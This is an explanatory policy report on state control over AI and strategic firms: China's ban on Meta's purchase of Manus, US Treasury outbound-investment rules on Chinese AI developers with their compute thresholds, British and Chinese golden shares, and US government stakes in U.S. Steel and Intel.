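Beijing gave only brief public reasons for the Manus ban. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the NDRC was concerned about data transfers and about foreign ownership of services that operate in China. The second concern is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise to close those services. The commerce ministry said more generally that companies that invest abroad, export technology or transfer data across borders must follow Chinese law and complete the required procedures.

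In April 2026 the NDRC also said it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely, particularly American attempts to invest in or buy technology developed in China. Reuters described the Manus order in August as part of tighter scrutiny of American investment in Chinese start-ups.

This goes further than the 2021 measures appear to require. Outside the defence sector, an investor has to file under those measures only if it would gain actual control. An American fund that wants 5% of a Chinese AI company may now face questions about the stake, even though the written rules would let it buy without filing.

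China has nevertheless said that it is open to foreign investment in technology, the South China Morning Post reported after the ban. The Hong Kong listings support this claim for minority shareholders, but after the Manus case, a foreign company that wants to buy a whole Chinese AI developer has little reason to rely on it.

### How founders and investors read the case

Before 2026, many Chinese founders thought that moving to Singapore would let them raise money or sell their companies to buyers anywhere. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the ban on the deal has had a chilling effect on founders and their investors, because this "Singapore strategy" no longer gives them that freedom. Barchart concludes that Chinese technology and talent remain under Beijing's jurisdiction wherever a company is registered. That conclusion is probably too broad to draw from one case in which Beijing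 had unusually strong leverage, but investors' lawyers should still take it into account.

The main danger for a venture capital firm is that it will not be able to sell its shares. Many of Manus's investors had already received their money when the order came, according to MarketBeat. American buyers may offer less for the next such company, insist on Chinese approval first, or not bid.

The order did not cut Manus off from capital. It raised more than $500 million within six weeks of becoming independent, but from investors with strong ties to China. A founder who wants American backers and an American buyer now has good reason to leave China before building anything there, since relocating after building its product did not work for Manus.

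## Which investments in Chinese AI does the United States restrict?

Since January 2025, the US Treasury has banned some American investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others. In October 2026, it proposed to ban most new private investment in any Chinese company that develops AI.

### Why limit a country's own investors?

China has plenty of its own capital, so the case for a ban depends on what American investors provide besides money. The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the rule now in force, lists the "intangible benefits" of American investment as prestige, help with management, contacts with investors and skilled staff, access to markets, and easier access to further finance. For instance, when Benchmark led Manus's funding round in April 2025, other investors could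 take it as a sign that the start-up was worth backing.

The Treasury fears that such help will speed up work that China's armed forces and intelligence services can use, because Beijing can compel private companies to hand over technology. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can" (quoted in Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

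This argument is most convincing for young companies. A start-up with ten engineers may learn a lot from a Californian investor on its board, whereas a developer that already has Tencent's backing can probably find advice, customers and more money at home.

### From an emergency order to a statute

President Biden started the programme on August 9, 2023, with Executive Order 14105. He declared a national emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies and told the Treasury to write rules for investments in chips, quantum technology and AI. The order covered China, including Hong Kong and Macau. After two rounds of public comment, the Treasury's rule took effect on January 2, 2025.

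Some members of Congress had wanted limits of this kind since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act became law on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defence act. It gave Biden's programme a basis in statute, whereas previously a later president could have ended the programme by revoking Biden's order.

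The Act left the technical details to the Treasury, as Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains. The Treasury published its proposed rule on October 22, 2026, and is taking comments until December 7. It must issue a final rule by March 13, 2027. Until then the 2025 rule stays in force, and the proposal is not retroactive, according to Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

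### How the current rule works

The rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. It covers purchases of shares, loans that can turn into shares, joint ventures, new operations in China and some stakes in foreign investment funds. An American company must also take all reasonable steps to stop foreign companies it controls from making banned investments.

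CFIUS reviews deals one at a time, but under the outbound rule investors must determine for themselves whether a deal is prohibited or notifiable. They can make a notifiable investment without asking permission, but must report it within 30 days after closing.

An investor that classifies a deal wrongly can be liable if a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed the facts. For an AI deal, such an inquiry means asking the developer how much computing power it used in training and what it expects customers to do with the model. The Treasury treats evasive answers as a warning sign.

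The rule defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set. The definition also includes any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on such a system. Since that covers much of the modern technology industry, the rule limits its reach based on the developer's intended use for the system and the amount of computing used to train it.

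| Test | Notifiable | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | AI designed for such a use among others | AI designed only for such a use, or that the developer intends for one |
| Other sensitive uses | AI intended for cyber security, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | None |
| Training computation | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
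| Training computation, mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^24 operations |
| Developer is on certain US blacklists | None | Any AI work that would otherwise be notifiable |

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run on all of them would pass 10^23 operations in about three days, 10^24 in a month and 10^25 in a little under ten months.

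The test for military use is harder to apply. Investment is prohibited in any system that the developer intends for military use. The notifiable category therefore covers only systems that have military features but that the developer intends to sell for other uses, and an investor may have only the developer's word about that intention.

A Chinese company that builds a product on someone else's model counts as an AI developer only if it does work such as designing or substantially modifying the model itself. A company that adjusts another developer's model only for internal use generally does not count, unless that use is sensitive.

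Wiseman and Tang report that in July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company. The Treasury evidently does not always overlook small investments.

### What the proposal would change

| | Rule in force since January 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
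| Technologies | Chips, quantum technology and AI | Adds biotechnology, hypersonic systems and more high-performance computing |
| AI developers | Banned, notifiable or unaffected, depending on use and computation | Banned |
| Blacklists that turn a notifiable deal into a prohibited one | Several Commerce, Treasury and State Department lists | Adds the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and a planned biotechnology list |
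| Americans who run foreign companies | May not knowingly direct a prohibited deal | Must also report notifiable deals they direct |
| Publicly traded shares | Generally exempt | Generally exempt |

The largest practical change concerns AI. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the Treasury's proposal would prohibit investment in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system". *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) says the proposal uses this term because President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in an executive order on September 29. The COINS Act still refers to artificial intelligence.

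The new name, "superintelligence", could easily mislead investors. Researchers normally use the word for AI far more capable than people, but the proposed definition includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones, according to *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) by the research firm Rhodium Group. The current definition is nearly as broad, although Rhodium Group treats this breadth as a major change. The more important change is that the proposed definition would drop the tests for use and computation.

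Rhodium Group attributes the end of the thresholds to the pace of progress, because no single number can separate advanced models from ordinary ones for long. Better models fall below a fixed threshold as developers learn to do more with the same computation. The flat ban avoids this problem, but it would treat a company that makes parcel-sorting software like a frontier lab. The Treasury would also lose some information, since investors would no longer report the AI deals that are legal today.

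Steptoe expected the longer list of countries to have little effect, because American sanctions already prevent most investment in the added countries. Russia might become an exception. Wiseman and Tang note that President Trump waived sanctions on Russia after a diesel deal, days before the Treasury published its proposal. The Act also names Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, but the Treasury says Venezuela does not currently meet the definition.

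Wiseman and Tang write that the rule would apply only to investments above the proposed $50,000 minimum. According to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026), the minimum exempts only deals that an investor would otherwise have to report. Inside BCI's account is more specific and probably right. If so, the minimum would not exempt any direct investment in a Chinese AI developer, because every such deal would be prohibited rather than reportable.

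Purchases of publicly traded shares would remain exempt, whether in New York or Hong Kong. An American could still buy shares in a Chinese developer such as MiniMax on the Hong Kong exchange, provided no other sanctions applied and the purchase did not bring a board seat or other special rights. This fits the Treasury's reasoning, because someone who buys shares from another investor on an exchange gives the company no advice and usually no new money.

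Some indirect investment would also remain legal. An American university or pension fund could commit up to $2 million to a foreign venture fund, or more if the fund gave a binding assurance that it would not use the money for a prohibited deal. Commitments made before the final rule took effect would be exempt too.

### A fund buys into a Chinese developer

Suppose an American venture fund wants to pay $20 million for 5% of a private company in Beijing. The company is not on any blacklist, and its only model is a general-purpose chatbot that took 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

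The model used 30 times as much computation as the threshold for notification but less than a third of the threshold for a ban. Under the current rule, the fund may buy the shares and must report the purchase. Under the proposal, it may not buy them. The answers change if the facts do:

| The fund's investment | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot, 3 × 10^24 operations | Notifiable | Prohibited |
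| Same model, but the developer intends it for weapons targeting | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Same computation, but mainly on genetic sequences | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Same chatbot, but the developer is on the Commerce Department's Entity List | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Model that controls warehouse robots, 3 × 10^22 operations | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| Model that composes music, 3 × 10^22 operations | Not covered | Prohibited |
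| Shares in the original developer, bought on an exchange after it lists, with no special rights | Exempt | Exempt |

The biological model is over the limit because the ban for models trained mainly on biological data starts at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the usual level. The higher limit would presumably apply to a model trained on a large body of ordinary text with a small amount of genetic data mixed in.

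If the fund lends the developer money with the right to convert the loan into shares, the loan and the conversion can count as separate transactions. The fund could lend legally today and later be prohibited from converting the loan because the developer has since trained a model using more than 10^25 operations.

### The inquiry into Benchmark

The best-known test of the current rule is Benchmark's investment in Manus. Semafor reported in May 2025 that the Treasury was examining it. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury struggled to justify its review after Manus moved to Singapore. No finding or penalty against Benchmark appears to be public.

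Under the rule's text, the move should not have settled the matter, because the rule depends on what an investor knows when it acquires the shares, and Manus still had its headquarters in China when Benchmark invested. Benchmark probably had a better argument about the technology. Manus had no foundation model of its own, so unless it had substantially modified someone else's, it may not have been developing an AI system in the sense the rule requires. Even if it was, the system would have had to meet one of the tests for use or computation.

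The proposal would weaken both defences. A company would count as Chinese if its main business activities were in China, wherever it had its formal headquarters, or if a Chinese person could direct its management. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury probably wrote the first test to prevent another case like Manus. Manus's agent software would fall under the new definition of AI. But the first test would not necessarily cover a company that had moved its staff and operations out of China before it sought American investment.

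### Did the rules reduce American investment?

American investors were once a major source of money for Chinese AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they took part in 401 investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. Those deals raised about $40 billion, including money from other investors in the same rounds.

American venture investment in China had already fallen sharply before President Biden's 2023 order introduced the first rules. It dropped from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022 across all industries, according to figures from the data company PitchBook that Reuters published in August 2023. Plausible causes include Beijing's campaign against its own technology companies, a weaker Chinese economy and higher interest rates.

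Investors may also have acted in anticipation of restrictions, which Congress had been debating for years. The American venture firm Sequoia announced in June 2023, two months before the order, that it would split from its Chinese arm, now called HSG. Anticipation could explain part of the fall, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the other causes.

There is less evidence from after January 2025. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, for chips and AI together, or nearly five a month. This rate is not directly comparable with the Georgetown researchers' count of AI deals for 2015 to 2021, which averaged about the same per month, because notifications include chip companies and leave out both prohibited deals and AI deals too minor to report. Still, the notifications show that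 the current rule has not stopped American investment in these industries altogether.

A better test would compare American investors with European and Gulf investors, whom the rule generally does not bind. If Americans stopped backing Chinese AI companies while the others continued, the rule would be the most likely cause. This would also suggest that non-American investors could replace some of the lost money and perhaps some of the expertise. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar restrictions, partly for this reason.

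The effect of the new rule will be harder to measure because Beijing began examining American investment in Chinese AI more closely in April 2026. If investment falls after the Treasury's final rule, either government could be responsible.

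## What does a golden share let a government do?

A golden share gives a government rights within a company, usually for a token price, whereas outbound investment rules restrict the company from outside. Britain created many golden shares when it privatised state industries in the 1980s, mostly to prevent foreign ownership. China's version puts an official on the board.

### How the share works

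Shareholders can normally change a British company's articles of association, which are its internal rules, with a 75% vote. A rule against foreign takeovers would therefore give little protection on its own, because shareholders would delete it if a bidder offered a high enough price.

A golden share, which British documents call a "special share", lets a government block changes to certain articles of a company's constitution. The company creates a class containing a single £1 share, which only a minister or someone acting for the government can hold. Any change to the protected articles then counts as a change to the rights of that class, so it needs the minister's written consent even if every other shareholder supports it.

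The protected rules typically cap foreign shareholdings and require British directors. Some companies also need the minister's approval to sell important assets or wind themselves up. The share carries almost none of a shareholder's ordinary rights. Under BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025), the minister may attend shareholders' meetings and speak on matters that affect the special share, but has no vote and no claim on profits.

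The government can end the arrangement at any time by having the company buy the share back for £1. Some shares also had a date in the 1990s by which the government could redeem them. For several regional electricity companies, that date was March 31, 1995, according to Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament.

### BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce

The defence company BAE Systems and the engine maker Rolls-Royce, which builds reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines, both have special shares. The table compares BAE's current terms with the articles of Rolls-Royce (2022).

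| | BAE Systems | Rolls-Royce |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign shareholders | None may hold more than 15% of the votes | The same |
| Board | More than half the directors must be British | At least half must be British |
| Chief executive and chair | The chief executive must be British, and so must a chair with executive duties | Both must be British, American or EU citizens, and at least one must be British |
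| Asset sales | No consent right | The minister must approve the sale of a quarter or more of the submarine-reactor business or of the whole group |
| Winding up | No consent right | The minister must approve a voluntary winding-up |

BAE's directors enforce its cap on foreign ownership, so the minister does not have to act. If they believe that a foreign investor has more than 15% of the votes, they must send it a notice to sell the excess, normally within 21 days. The shares named in the notice lose their votes at once, and the company sells them itself if the investor does not. A foreign bidder cannot avoid the cap by using a British subsidiary, because a company counts as foreign if foreigners hold more than 30% of its votes or make up a third of its board.

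The special share does not require BAE to get the minister's consent to sell a factory or a whole division. A British-owned company could also buy all of BAE without breaching the cap on foreign shareholdings.

Rolls-Royce's terms cover asset sales, but they would suit an AI lab poorly because they measure a sale by its price or by its share of the company's assets and profits. A lab that sells another company a copy of its model weights keeps the original, and might charge much less than a quarter of its own value for the copy.

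### The ruling against BAA's share

The British government held special shares in 12 privatised companies in December 1987, according to Hansard's *Golden shares* (1987). They included British Telecom, British Gas, the carmaker Jaguar and BAA, which owned seven airports. In 1995 a minister, Sir George Young, gave Parliament a newer list and said it was "not possible to define in advance" when the government would use its rights.

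Such open-ended discretion was a problem under EU law, which bans restrictions on the movement of capital between member states. The European Commission took Britain to the EU's Court of Justice over its golden share in BAA. Under the terms quoted in the judgment, *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Vereinigtes Königreich Grossbritannien und Nordirland* (2003), BAA needed the minister's consent to give up an airport, lose voting control of a subsidiary that owned one, or wind itself up. Nobody, British or foreign, could hold more than 15% of the votes.

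Britain argued that company law lets any company issue different classes of shares, and that BAA's rules treated all nationalities alike and kept nobody out of the market. The Commission replied that the state had created these rights through legislation, so they did not come from the normal working of company law.

The court ruled against Britain on May 13, 2003. It held that equal treatment was not enough, because the rules affected the position of anyone who bought shares and could therefore discourage investors from other member states.

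Britain chose not to argue that the share served the public interest, so the court never considered whether it could be justified. A judgment on Spanish rules the same day gives a better idea of what would have been acceptable. In its press release on both cases, *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003), the European Court of Justice accepts that a government may restrict investment to secure energy or telecommunications supplies in a crisis. Spain still lost, because its officials had very broad discretion to refuse consent and investors could not know in advance when they would use it. A year earlier the court had upheld Belgium's special shares in two gas companies, where the grounds for intervention were much narrower.

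If France wanted a golden share in Mistral, it would need to state specific security grounds for refusing consent and give investors a way to challenge a refusal.

The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* reported that the ruling could end golden shares in 24 other British companies. Britain gave up its rights in BAA, and the Commission closed the case in October 2004, according to European Sources Online. But the government kept its special shares in BAE and Rolls-Royce. The EU treaties give governments more freedom over arms production than over airports.

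### Royal Mail

EU rules no longer bound Britain when it negotiated a new golden share in 2024. EP Group, the Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský's company, wanted to buy the parent of Royal Mail, the national postal service, for about £3.6 billion. Ministers obtained the golden share and a long list of contractual promises.

The UK government's golden share in Royal Mail gives it narrow powers. Royal Mail needs the government's permission to move its headquarters, central operations or tax residence out of the UK, according to the UK Government's *Royal Mail remains based in UK in deal to bolster key services*. The BBC's *Royal Mail takeover by Czech billionaire approved* reports that the share also requires approval for major changes of ownership. According to the government's own summary, which is probably more reliable, the owner only has to notify a minister before selling Royal Mail.

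Most of the stricter terms are in EP Group's *Deed of Undertaking* (2024). For five years, with some exceptions, the owner may take money out of Royal Mail only if Royal Mail's net debt is no more than twice its annual operating earnings before depreciation and its deliveries are at least as punctual as in 2023–24. The minister can require EP Group to pay for an outside monitor from a large accountancy firm, who owes a duty of care to the minister. The minister can also ask a court to order compliance.

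These promises generally lapse if Křetínský's group sells Royal Mail. The limits on relocation are in Royal Mail's articles of association, so they also bind any later owner. A government that wanted to keep an AI lab in the country through changes of ownership would have the same reason to prefer a golden share to a contract with the buyer.

The government also approved the takeover under the National Security and Investment Act, on condition that Royal Mail could continue to provide services that support national security, as Printweek's *Gov't rubberstamps Royal Mail takeover national security requirement* reported. The law firm Keystone Law argues that this Act makes golden shares redundant in most circumstances. That is largely true for takeovers, but ministers could not use the Act to stop a company from moving its headquarters abroad under the same owners, because there would be no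 deal to review.

### How often have ministers used their rights?

The British government has not published a full count of consents and refusals, but ministers seem to have used golden shares mainly to bargain. In 1988 they let BP buy the oil company Britoil after BP gave assurances about its Scottish operations. In 1989 they waived the share in Jaguar so that Ford could buy the company. In 1996 they said they would use a special share to block an American bid for the electricity generator National Power, and the bidder gave up.

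Golden shares can deter bids, so a small number of refusals would not show that they had little effect. A foreign company that reads BAE's articles of association has no reason to prepare a bid, and no record exists of decisions not to bid.

No British developer of frontier models is publicly known to be subject to a golden share. The state never owned these companies, so it could not create one by privatising them, and Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014 without granting one. The nearest case is QinetiQ, a defence research company that works on military AI. Hansard (2003) includes it in the government's list of special shares.

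A lab's owners could still agree to a golden share in return for something they wanted. In July 2026, creditors trying to take over Thames Water, a heavily indebted utility, offered the government a golden share to avoid nationalisation, according to *Thames Water creditors offer government 'golden share' to fend off nationalisation* (Conchie, 2026).

### China's 1% stakes

Chinese officials call their version of the golden share a "special management share". The state normally buys about 1% of a company's Chinese subsidiary through a fund and appoints one director. The policy began with news and media. Rules on internet news services that took effect in 2017 provided for such shares in qualifying companies.

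The best-known case is ByteDance. In April 2021 a company called WangTouZhongWen bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which held licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. WangTouZhongWen belonged to three state bodies: a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state broadcaster's group and an investment company owned by the city of Beijing. WangTouZhongWen appointed Wu Shugang, an official from the Cyberspace Administration, to the subsidiary's three-member board.

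The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that the subsidiary's charter gave Wu a say in business strategy, investment plans, mergers, the use of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. He could also appoint the person in charge of censoring content. These powers go far beyond what a 1% shareholder normally has. But they apply to the Chinese subsidiary, not to the parent company in the Cayman Islands. TikTok has said that the stake does not affect ByteDance's business outside China.

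In January 2023, a subsidiary of the same Cyberspace Administration fund took 1% of a Guangzhou company in Alibaba's digital media business. The Financial Times reported that officials wanted more control over content on the video site Youku and the browser company UCWeb. A state-backed investor reportedly took a similar stake in a Tencent media subsidiary that October. Neither stake was in the unit that develops the parent company's AI models.

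Weibo, a social network listed in New York, has disclosed to American investors that a state-backed company paid about 10.7 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million) for 1% of a Weibo subsidiary in 2020. The stake lets the buyer appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future financing.

### What the stakes change

Researchers have little direct evidence about what these shares change. Only a few companies are known to have them, and those companies were already heavily regulated. Their boards do not publish minutes, so outsiders cannot tell how often a state director has changed a decision.

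Research on ordinary state investment is better. *Special Deals from Special Investors* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) uses China's company registration records to trace private owners with equity ties to the state. These owners' share of registered capital rose by almost 20 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, and the largest private owners were the most likely to have direct state investors. The study suggests that companies may gain from a state shareholder as well as give up some independence, but it does not measure the effect of a 1% stake with special rights.

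Among leading model developers, ByteDance is the clearest case of a group with a golden share. None is publicly known at Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot or DeepSeek, though Zhipu has ordinary state investors, including funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu that invested in March 2025. Zhipu and MiniMax are unlikely to have a golden share in their listed companies, because Hong Kong's stock exchange generally makes early investors give up special rights when a company lists. A subsidiary could still have one.

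### Does the share itself give Beijing its influence?

A British golden share mostly lets a minister veto listed changes, and the company can otherwise ignore it. In China, a state-appointed director takes part in ordinary decisions and hears about plans before the company carries them out. The share that the US government received in U.S. Steel in 2025 has some features of both.

Beijing's power over companies does not seem to come from these 1% stakes, since it has used that power without them. In 2018 regulators made ByteDance close a popular joke app, and its founder publicly apologised, three years before the state bought its share. In April 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), nearly two years before the purchase in Guangzhou. Beijing also forced Meta to give up Manus without any known golden share in the company.

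The board seat would also give a private investor with the same 1% stake much less influence than it would give the government. The other two directors can outvote the government's director unless the charter includes a veto, but they have good reason to agree with an official whose agency regulates the company's products.

The share probably still adds to a government's regulatory powers, because a director can object while the company is setting its budget or choosing an editor, whereas a regulator usually sees a product when it is nearly finished. The case for the share would be much stronger with evidence that a director had stopped a plan to which no regulator had objected.

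Beijing needs a board seat even less for AI models. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The agency can therefore keep a model off the Chinese market whether or not the state owns a share in its developer.

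## What has the US government gained from its company stakes since 2025?

Golden shares were rare in the United States until June 2025, when President Trump required one in U.S. Steel before he would let a Japanese company buy it. Two months later the government agreed to take a stake that made it the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel. By December 1, 2026, it had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. None of them appears to be a frontier lab, although both Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have raised the idea of the government taking a stake in one.

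### The price of approving the U.S. Steel deal

Nippon Steel notified CFIUS in March 2024 that it planned to buy U.S. Steel. CFIUS referred the case to President Biden that December, and he prohibited the purchase on January 3, 2025. His order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (Federal Register, 2025), cited "credible evidence" that Nippon Steel might threaten national security but did not describe that evidence.

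In April Trump told CFIUS to review the deal again from the beginning. In his order of June 13, 2025, he repeated Biden's finding that the deal posed a danger but concluded that conditions could deal with it. He kept the ban but amended it so that it applies unless the companies sign a national security agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter". A breach could therefore put Nippon Steel's whole purchase in doubt, a much more serious threat than a fine.

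The purchase closed that month for nearly $15 billion, and Nippon Steel promised to invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel's plants. The companies disclosed parts of the agreement in securities filings but did not publish the whole text. According to Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025), the government can appoint one director and veto certain decisions:

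- cuts to the promised investment;
- a change of name or headquarters;
- closing or idling plants;
- moving production or jobs abroad;
- buying competing American businesses;
- some decisions on trade, labour and foreign suppliers.

The share itself probably has no economic value. One specialist quoted by S&P Global understood that it carried no equity and served mainly to secure the board seat. The law firm Weil points out that the government's rights cover only U.S. Steel, not Nippon Steel's business elsewhere.

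The consent clause names Trump personally. While he is president, the listed decisions need written consent from him or someone he designates. Under any other president, they need the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told the Associated Press that the share belonged to "whoever the president is", which does not match the clause's wording.

In a letter of November 20, 2025, Trump (2025) designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board. The companies had said this seat was for an "independent director". Shapiro may be independent of Nippon Steel, but he works for the government, and his appointment ends when he leaves that job unless Trump decides otherwise.

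### Granite City

The government first relied on the golden share within three months of receiving it. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois in November but keep paying the roughly 800 workers there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called the company's chief executive, Dave Burritt, and said that he would not allow it and that Trump would use the golden share, according to Fortune (2025). On September 19, U.S. Steel announced that it would keep supplying slabs to the plant "indefinitely".

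The White House said it had blocked U.S. Steel's decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", as Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) reported. So Trump seems not to have formally refused consent, though critics often write that he exercised the share. U.S. Steel declined to discuss the matter. But within days of an official's call, the company dropped a plan it had already announced. This is good evidence that the government changed what a company did, which is much harder to show for its other stakes.

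The evidence on Granite City's blast furnaces is weaker. U.S. Steel restarted one of the two on March 30, 2026, and hired about 400 people to support it. U.S. Steel (2026) attributed the restart to customer demand. SMM's *US Steel Restarts Blast Furnace at Granite City Works* (2025) reports that the company had earlier said the golden share had nothing to do with it.

Granite City's troubles also probably had little to do with foreign ownership. U.S. Steel had idled one furnace there in 2019 and the other in 2023, before Nippon Steel bought the company. CFIUS can impose conditions only for risks that arise from a deal, but the companies had agreed to a government veto over plant closures in general, so officials did not need to show a link to Japanese ownership. The protection for Granite City expires in 2027, while the other plants keep theirs until 2035.

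The golden share also affected the company's 2026 contract talks with the steelworkers' union. Labour experts quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) thought the share gave the union some job protections that it would normally have to bargain for. But U.S. Steel can still move work to non-union plants within the country, which was one of the union's main fears. The company might hesitate to raise wages, because it needs the government's permission to change many of its plans if the market weakens.

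### What Intel gave and what it got

On August 22, 2025, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, to the Commerce Department for about $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that the government had already promised under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out two parts with different prices:

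| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of Intel's main grant, paid early | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million, issued as Intel receives the money | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave, a Pentagon chip programme | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million, held in escrow until Intel receives the money | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 on average |

Intel's shares had recently closed at $24.80 (Lincicome, 2026, *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism*), so the government got a discount of about 17% at the other shareholders' expense.

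The government must vote for the directors and proposals that Intel's board recommends. It can vote as it likes if Intel would break the agreement, if a vote would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government, or if a vote would keep Intel from meeting its obligations. The second exception is rather broad and might cover a merger that officials disliked. Intel's list of the government's rights includes no board seat, and Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the government has no information rights either.

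Intel also issued the government warrants, which are rights to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The government can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design, falls below 51% within five years. In late October 2026 the government's main stake was worth about $41 billion, or roughly $95 a share. At that price, the warrant shares would be worth about $18 billion more than the government would pay for them, before allowing for the new shares' effect on the price. Intel's other shareholders would bear that cost, so the warrants strongly discourage a sale of the foundry business.

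But in taking its stake in Intel, the government gave up some of its contractual power to make the company build what it had promised. The agreement releases Intel from most of its obligations under the main grant, as far as the law allows. Roytburg reports that it also ended the government's rights to reclaim money or share profits under an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

### How much money has the government made?

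The Intel stake cost $8.9 billion and was at one point worth $61 billion, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. In October it was worth about $41 billion, a paper gain of roughly $32 billion. The gain to taxpayers is even larger if the government would otherwise have given Intel the money as a gift.

Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, is unconvinced. *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026) cites a Cato estimate that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less in August 2026 if its shares had only kept pace with the chip industry. The government's 9.9% share of that difference is about $27 billion, most of its paper gain. Lincicome attributes much of the difference to investors who expect political favours, and some to the turnaround under Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu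 Tan. He also finds that the other stakes have returned little and that several were worth less in early August than when the government bought them.

### The rest of the portfolio

| Kind of right | What the government gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passive equity | Part of the company's value, with votes it must mostly cast as the board recommends | Intel, 9.9% |
| Other equity | Part of the company's value; other terms differ and are not always public | MP Materials, 15%; L3Harris's missile business, $1 billion; the chip-equipment start-up xLight, $150 million |
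| Warrants | A right to buy shares later at a fixed price | Intel, about 5% more if it gives up majority ownership of its foundry business |
| Consent rights | A veto over listed decisions | U.S. Steel, which also has a government director |
| Planned stakes | Shares in return for subsidies, once the parties agree final terms | Nine quantum computing deals announced in one week |

Published totals for the portfolio differ because some sources count companies, others count deals, and some include stakes that are not final. On July 26, 2026, Roytburg reported $26.7 billion in 30 deals. Four days later, *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations tracker, listed $27.7 billion in 39 deals. Based on the two breakdowns, seven of the nine extra deals came from the Commerce Department and two from the Defense Department.

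The seven are probably letters of intent that Commerce signed with chip companies that month. Each letter required the company to give the government a stake, according to the Daily Herald. The letters were worth $874 million in total, according to the title of the announcement Lincicome cites, and that explains most of the extra $1 billion. Cato's tally was still only 31 deals in mid-August.

By late October The Wall Street Journal had counted 43 deals in more than 40 companies, and the Council on Foreign Relations put the money at about $30 billion. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, used Cato's count of 40 companies in November. These figures are compatible, since one company can make several deals. The portfolio has grown, since an earlier Cato estimate, cited by Fortune (2026) in early June, was only 20 companies. Between July and November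 the number of companies rose by about a third but the money by only about a tenth, so the newer stakes are mostly small.

### Which laws allow this?

Trump relied on section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the statute behind CFIUS, for the golden share in U.S. Steel. That section does not mention golden shares, but companies that accepted one to save their deal have little reason to challenge it.

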